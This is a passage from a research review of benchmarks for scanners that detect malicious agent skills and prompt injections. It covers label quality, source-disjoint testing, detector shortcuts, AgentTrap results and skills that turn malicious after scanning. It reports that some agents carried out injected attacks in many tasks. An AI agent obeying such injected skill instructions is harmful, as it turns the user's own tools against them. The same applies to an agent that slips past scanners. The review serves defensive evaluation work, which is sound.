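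Comparing files removes only exact duplicates. One publisher supplied 85 of the 157 skills found by Liu and colleagues. Each poses as a different brand, but they share 26 identical lines. The brand-specific text makes the files differ, so the comparison removed none of the 85. The second review relabelled or excluded only 62 skills, so between 23 and 85 of the 95 remaining malicious skills come from this publisher. A scanner can catch or miss all of them depending on whether it recognises the shared template. This may partly explain why recall on the 95 skills ranged from 9.5% to 98.9% in the comparison of models described earlier.

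### Labels from running the skill

Instead of judging skills found on a hub, researchers can construct attacks and check that they work. *MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills: the 703 real ones, 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and 3,214 that a Qwen LLM wrote. The researchers defined 108 combinations of attack channel, behaviour and placement, and had the LLM write skills for each, based on known malicious software packages and known prompt injections.

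Each constructed skill comes with a list of expected signs, such as a contacted address or an opened file. A coding agent in a container then receives a harmless request that matches the skill's advertised purpose, while monitoring software records what the agent and its programs do. A program looks for the expected signs in this record. A second LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, also judges whether each expected behaviour occurred and gives its confidence. The skill enters the benchmark if at least one behaviour *e* satisfies this condition:

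a recorded sign matches *e*, or the judge's confidence in *e* is at least 0.7

If the skill fails, the writing model gets an explanation and tries again, up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 85.6% passed.

This evidence is stronger for attacks in code than for prompt injections. Attacks in code leave files, processes and connections behind, with a median of seven matching signs per skill. Prompt injections leave no such traces, so their labels depend mainly on the judge, which accepts an injection if the agent either obeyed it or recognised the attack and refused. Counting refusals is reasonable, since an attack is malicious even if it fails. But when the agent refused, "verified by running" means that one model flagged the attack and another confirmed it, which is close to what an LLM-based scanner does.

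Two reviewers checked 300 constructed skills, 100 for each type of channel, and accepted every label. By the formula in the previous section, the error rate could still be as high as 1.3%. Yang and colleagues found two skills without any malicious content in their sample of 150, but only because scanners had "missed" them, so there could be others. These two errors and four faulty labels in the OASB benchmark affect 6 of the 886 skills labeled malicious and can shift overall recall by at most 0.7 percentage points. Labels on constructed attacks thus appear much more reliable than labels on real ones.

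The 4,000 benign skills have weaker labels. *MalSkillBench* treats them as benign because they are among the most downloaded skills on ClawHub and passed the hub's security screening. If the screening missed an attack in one of them, the benchmark would count a scanner's correct detection as a false alarm.

The benchmark tests ten tools in 12 configurations:

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
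|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with LLM | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.886 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.856 |
| Cisco skill-scanner, with LLM | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.807 |
| skillscan-security | 84.0% | 63.6% | 56.6% | 0.676 |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% | 59.1% | 0.509 |
| Cisco skill-scanner, static | 35.6% | 9.6% | 78.5% | 0.490 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 0.438 |
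| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | 28.7% | 13.7% | 67.3% | 0.402 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.355 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor, static | 18.6% | 5.7% | 76.2% | 0.299 |
| SkillScan (by Nathan Mitchem) | 14.5% | 6.1% | 70.0% | 0.240 |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% | 28.5% | 0.133 |

VirusTotal probably raised only four false alarms because ClawHub screens its skills with VirusTotal, so a skill that VirusTotal rejected was unlikely to become popular enough to enter the benign set. VirusTotal's recall also depends on the data. It is 21.6% here but 87.9% on the real skills alone, which would move it from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

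### Attacks written and judged by language models

One clear advantage of constructed attacks is that a benchmark can include as many of a given kind as it needs. Only 12 of the 703 real skills try to change the agent's goals, identity or instructions instead of attacking the computer, which is too few to measure how well a scanner detects such attacks.

The drawback is that LLMs wrote the attacks, judged them and power several of the scanners under test. A scanner might do better on attacks written by a related model, because it finds the style familiar. The results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough check. They ran four scanners with three models on 150 attacks from *MalSkillBench*, all written by Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.6 had an advantage on these, it should do better relative to the other models than it does overall:

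| Average recall of four scanners | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Qwen-written attacks | 85.8% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| On all seven datasets | 86.1% | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Qwen3.6 averages about five points below GPT-5.4 in both rows, so there is no sign of an advantage. But its recall was the highest of the three models in skill-scanner and AI-Infra-Guard, and the lowest in SkillSpector and skill-vetter.

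A scanner could also benefit from using the same model as the judge, since the benchmark contains only prompt injections that this model accepted. In *MalSkillBench*, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner both ran on the judge's model, GPT-5.4-mini, and caught 74.8% and 83.1% of the prompt injections. Sentry's scanner, which used a Claude model, caught 97.6%. This is also evidence against such an advantage, although the three scanners differ in many other ways that could hide the model's effect.

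Neither comparison can reveal a weakness that all the models share. Prompt injections made up 414 of the 543 candidates that failed verification. Many of them presumably didn't work, but some may have been too subtle for the judge to recognise. An LLM-based scanner would probably miss those too, so leaving them out of the benchmark would make every such scanner's recall look too high. Testing the scanners on the rejected candidates, with human labels, would show how large this effect is.

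### Labels from repeated human review

Hou and Yang instead had people review the same skills several times. Their early test set had 400 skills, 89 of them malicious. The first labels came from comparing the results of two scanners, ClawVet and the first layer of SkillSieve, and a person labeled only the skills on which the scanners disagreed. The other 243 skills got the label both scanners assigned, although one of the scanners was part of the system being tested.

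The current set has 390 skills, 55 of them malicious, and people have reviewed all of them over several rounds. On this set, the precision of SkillSieve's first layer fell from 58% to 34%, and ClawVet's fell from 33% to 16%. The labels may not be the only reason, since the selection of skills and the programs could also have changed.

A final audit in July 2026 changed one label, and Hou and Yang recalculated their scores. One change among 390 labels suggests that the labels have settled, at least by the team's own criteria. Even one label matters in a set this small, because each malicious skill accounts for 1.8 percentage points of recall. Yang and colleagues reviewed the labels for the 157 skills, but no outside team has yet reviewed these.

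This kind of review is hard to extend to larger benchmarks. At 15 to 30 minutes per skill, one round takes about 100 to 200 hours for the 390 skills and would take about 2,000 to 4,000 hours for the 7,944 skills in *MalSkillBench*.

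## Do the scores hold for new sources and new attacks?

Even with correct labels, a test can be too easy if its examples resemble those the developers used to train or tune their scanner. Researchers often pool labelled examples from several collections, set aside a random part for testing and train a classifier on the rest. The score measures how well the classifier handles more examples from the same collections, but a hub needs to know how well the classifier handles skills from authors and attackers that no collection includes yet.

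### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Items from one collection often share authors, templates and formatting as well as a label. Suppose one collection has 500 malicious skills, all with the heading "Prerequisites", and another has 500 benign skills without that heading. A classifier can label all 1,000 correctly by looking only for the heading. It would get a perfect score on a random split, because the training and test sets both contain skills from both collections. But it would flag harmless skills in a third collection where honest authors also use that heading.

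Near-copies make the problem worse. Take the 85 similar skills by one publisher that the previous section described. If 70% of the skills go into training, 20% into testing and 10% into choosing settings, about 60 of those 85 would be in the training data and 17 in the test. More generally, the chance that a test skill with *k* close relatives has at least one of them in the training data is about:

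1 − 0.3ᵏ

This is 70% for one relative and 97% for three. A source-disjoint test avoids the problem by keeping whole collections out of training.

### Three ways to split 9,740 skills

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a random split with two stricter ones. Eleven of the benchmark's 13 collections supplied usable malicious skills. Removing copies reduced the malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539. They then dropped another 34 whose text also had a benign label, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills.

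For the structure-disjoint test, they grouped malicious skills with similar templates and kept each group on one side of the split. They first replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders, then scored the similarity of two skills:

similarity = 0.36 G + 0.28 W + 0.14 L + 0.12 B + 0.10 C

G is the overlap in three-word sequences, W is the similarity of weighted word counts, L is the overlap in structural lines, and B is the overlap in words for sensitive behaviour. C is the extent to which one text contains the words of the other. Linking pairs of skills that scored at least 0.68 produced 4,588 groups, 3,219 of which contained only one skill.

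The source-disjoint test held back three whole collections: SkillHarm, the ATR Skill Security Benchmark and SkillFortifyBench. It excluded eight skills that also appeared in other collections.

They trained three classifiers on the main text of each skill. The best one gives each word a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that skill but rare elsewhere, and then draws a boundary between the two classes. Its macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting malicious skills and one for detecting benign skills:

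| Test | What stays out of the training data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The test skills | 0.932 |
| Structure-disjoint | The test skills and malicious skills with similar templates | 0.916 |
| Source-disjoint | All skills from three collections | 0.665 |

Wang and colleagues' structure-disjoint split kept similar malicious templates on the same side, either training or test. This lowered the score only slightly, so template overlap explains little of the drop on new sources. But they didn't group the benign skills, so similar ones could still be on both sides.

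### The errors are mostly false alarms

In the source-disjoint test, the classifier caught 802 of 839 malicious skills, a recall of 95.6%. It also flagged 340 of 545 benign skills, or 62.4%, compared with 9.4% in the random test. The two F1 scores are:

malicious: 2 × 802 / (2 × 802 + 340 + 37) ≈ 0.81

benign: 2 × 205 / (2 × 205 + 340 + 37) ≈ 0.52

The classifier rejects most harmless skills, though someone who saw only the usual F1 of 0.81 might consider it usable. It flags 95.6% of malicious skills and 62.4% of benign ones, a ratio of only about 1.5. Even skillscan-security's simple finding for undeclared network use, discussed earlier, had a ratio of 1.65 on other test skills.

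The benign training data may explain much of this. A single collection, SkillTrustBench, supplied about 97% of the benign skills outside the held-back collections, so the classifier had little chance to learn what benign skills from other sources look like. Malicious skills also outnumbered benign ones by about four to one. Balancing the classes lowered the false positive rate to 43.3% and raised macro-F1 to 0.710, which is still far below the random-split result. Layout alone is an unlikely explanation, because a model that used only formatting reached a macro-F1 of 0.486 on the random split.

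The exact rate of 62.4% depends heavily on which collections the researchers held back. Of the 545 benign test skills, the classifier flagged 293 of the 455 from the ATR benchmark and 47 of the 90 from SkillFortifyBench. The failure therefore isn't limited to one collection, but two collections are a narrow sample of honest authors.

Recall on new attacks may be lower than the measured recall. Most of the malicious test skills came from SkillHarm, and about 42% of SkillHarm's skills share a template group with skills from SkillSafetyBench, which wasn't held out. Removing exact duplicates didn't reduce this overlap because the two collections have no identical texts.

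### Existing scanners on the held-back sources

The three scanners that Wang and colleagues ran on the same test skills, mentioned earlier for their poor results, also had a lower macro-F1 than the classifier:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.665 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.349 |
| Cisco, with behavioural analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.308 |
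| SkillSpector, static | 0% | 0.6% | 0.281 |

A program that flagged every skill would have a macro-F1 of 0.377 on this test data, higher than any of the three scanners achieved. SkillFortify had an advantage because its developer also created SkillFortifyBench, one of the collections in the test data. Without that collection, its macro-F1 fell from 0.349 to 0.254.

These figures understate how well the scanners perform at a hub. The scanners received only the main text of each skill, so they couldn't inspect scripts, and SkillSpector ran without its LLM stage. The missing files may help explain why SkillSpector's static mode did much better for Yang and colleagues, who supplied the whole folder whenever a dataset had one.

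### The same problem with prompts

Fomin ran a similar comparison for prompts, using the linear probes and the 105,000 prompts described earlier, which come from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher divides the pooled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test once. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, each part is a complete dataset, so the probe has never encountered any prompts from the dataset it must classify. (Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this test, leaving 17.)

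The results use AUC, the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless prompt:

| Model supplying the activations | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama, the probe's score drops from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 on a new dataset. This means it ranks the two prompts wrongly in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often.

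Part of the gap could come from how it was calculated. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so an AUC can't be calculated for each of them separately, and Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. The scores for each dataset come from a probe trained on different data, and pooling them lowers the AUC if the probes' scores are scaled differently.

Accuracy on a single dataset, which doesn't have this problem, also fell. A probe trained partly on ordinary business emails from the Enron dataset wrongly flagged 0.8% of other emails from that dataset, while a probe trained without Enron emails wrongly flagged 17.4%. Across six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points, although the two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples.

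Results also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks placed in tool outputs, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model. A developer could not have predicted this from a high cross-validation score.

### Evidence that classifiers learn shortcuts

If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Prompts therefore contain enough information for attack detectors to use this shortcut, but the result doesn't prove that they do.

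More direct evidence comes from the weights that a detector gives to individual features. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept. He trained the detector on all the datasets, then again with each one left out, and calculated how much of a feature's weight remained in the worst case:

retention of feature *j* = the smallest value of (weight of *j* without dataset *i*) / (weight of *j* with all datasets)

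A feature that reflects a real sign of attack should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature had seemed to separate malicious from benign prompts well, but it kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. If a feature that keeps half its weight or less counts as a shortcut, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama and 22 of 50 with Gemma. Other cut-offs gave shares between 14% and 56%.

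However, removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The gap also persists on datasets that contain both classes, so recognising single-class datasets can't fully explain it.

Another experiment, by Fomin, suggests that the problem is hard to fix because some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help detect attacks. When he removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. He tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved performance by 0.7 points. Shire and Kim's retraining experiment on PIDS-Bench also suggests that the problem is hard to fix, since extra harmless prompts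 helped mainly with test prompts written in the same style.

### Skills from new authors

A classifier can learn to recognise authors even within a single hub. Hou and Yang trained a classifier for SkillSieve with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.918 on skills held back from training, but F1 fell to 0.671 when no author appeared in both the training and test data.

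The classifier's results also varied much more between test groups of authors, with the standard deviation rising from 0.011 to 0.176. A few authors publish many of the known malicious skills, so one prolific attacker can dominate a group.

Hou and Yang don't let the classifier approve skills, because every threshold they tried missed attacks by unfamiliar authors. They use it only in the optional shortcut described earlier, which rejects the most suspicious skills. They chose the shortcut's threshold using skills from authors held out of training, and 129 of 130 rejections at that threshold were correct. The classifier may therefore be reliable enough to reject the most obvious attacks.

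### Skills from hubs and constructed skills

LLM-based scanners don't learn from a hub's labelled skills in the same way, but their results also vary with the source. The next table averages the recall that Yang and colleagues measured for the twelve combinations of four scanners and three models:

| Dataset | Origin of the attacks | Average recall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild | Hubs | 68.5% | 9.5–98.9% |
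| MalSkillBench, real skills | Hubs | 86.9% | 45.6–100% |
| Skill-Inject | Constructed | 86.3% | 65.0–95.0% |
| MalSkillBench, constructed skills | Constructed | 88.0% | 74.0–94.7% |
| OASB | Constructed | 91.8% | 64.5–98.9% |
| SkillBench-1650 | Constructed | 94.8% | 84.0–99.3% |
| SkillTrustBench | Constructed | 95.2% | 88.7–99.3% |

Recall was generally lower and more variable on skills from hubs than on constructed attacks. Yang and colleagues say this is because constructed attacks follow a limited set of patterns, while hub skills come from many independent authors. The labels for hub skills are also less certain (see the previous section). A developer who tests a scanner only on constructed attacks may therefore overestimate how many real attacks it will catch.

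The pattern has exceptions. Skillscan-security, which uses only static rules, caught 98.9% and 92.5% of the attacks in the two hub datasets but as few as 53.8% in a constructed one. Its rules may fit the known campaigns on hubs especially well. SkillSpector's static mode caught 95.8% in one hub dataset and 41.2% in the other, so a good result on one collection of real skills doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

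New constructed attacks can also be much harder than familiar ones, as skill-vetter's many misses on SkillSafetyBench showed.

### Testing scanners on AgentTrap

*AgentTrap* is another test on material that most of the scanners' developers did not help create. Each of its 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks gives an agent an ordinary request, such as editing a document, and a skill installed for the job. Ten of the malicious tasks use dangerous skills from ClawHub. For the other 81, the researchers added an attack to a popular type of harmless skill.

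Before running any agents, they scanned the skill folders:

| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 91) | Benign flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, static | 26 | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues, rules only | 31 | 7 |
| Liu and colleagues, rules and LLM | 44 | 3 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, rules and LLM | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own LLM judge | 80 | 2 |

The best outside scanner caught 50 of 91, or 55%. Its recall was 82.5% in its developers' own test. The results aren't directly comparable, because the developers counted careless skills as well as malicious ones, and the AgentTrap team may not have reproduced the scanner exactly.

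AgentTrap's own judge did much better, at 88%. But the same team wrote both the attacks and the judge's instructions from its own analysis of likely attacks, so the judge may be tuned to this benchmark. It would need to be tested on another team's attacks before its score could be compared with the others. AgentTrap's tasks also cover 16 kinds of harm fairly evenly, whereas a few kinds dominate on ClawHub, so a scanner that specialises in those few could do better on ClawHub than on this benchmark.

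Disguised versions of known malicious skills also passed most of the scanners that researchers tested on them.

Whether an agent carries out an attack that a scanner missed depends on the model and the software it runs in. With only basic tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the attack in 17 of the 91 tasks and Kimi K2.6 in 75. GPT-5.4-mini carried out 43 attacks with basic tools and 64 in OpenAI's Codex, partly because in Codex it got far enough to encounter the attack in more tasks.

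### A verdict covers only the version scanned

Even a correct verdict can mislead people who rely on it later, because the skill's author can change the skill after the scan. In a 2026 campaign on skills.sh, cloned skills turned malicious after they had gained installs.

The campaign also shows why popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe. A skill's install count doesn't reset when its contents change, so it includes installs by users who chose earlier versions.

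One safeguard is to attach each verdict to a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so a hub or an agent can check whether the files have changed since the scan. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's static scanner for their tests, they compared file hashes to make sure they were scanning the same versions as the hub. Their rebuilt scanner gave the same verdicts as ClawHub's on all six skills they checked.

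If the hash has changed, the skill needs a new scan before anyone installs the update. ClawHub scans each new version, but a hub that only indexes other people's code repositories may not detect a change immediately. With one scan a day, a malicious change would go unscanned for 12 hours on average. People who have the harmless version are safe from the change until they update, so automatic updates without a new scan would put them at risk too.

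A hash can't protect against changes outside the folder, such as new contents at an address the skill refers to. Hou and Yang name this as the main limitation of SkillSieve's first layer, which reads only the files. They consider delayed attacks the hardest case for all methods, because the harmful part looks inactive during the scan. A hub can reduce this risk by requiring authors to include everything in the package, or by allowing only downloads whose hashes the author declared in advance. Either rule would also exclude some honest skills, such as those that always install the latest version of a program.
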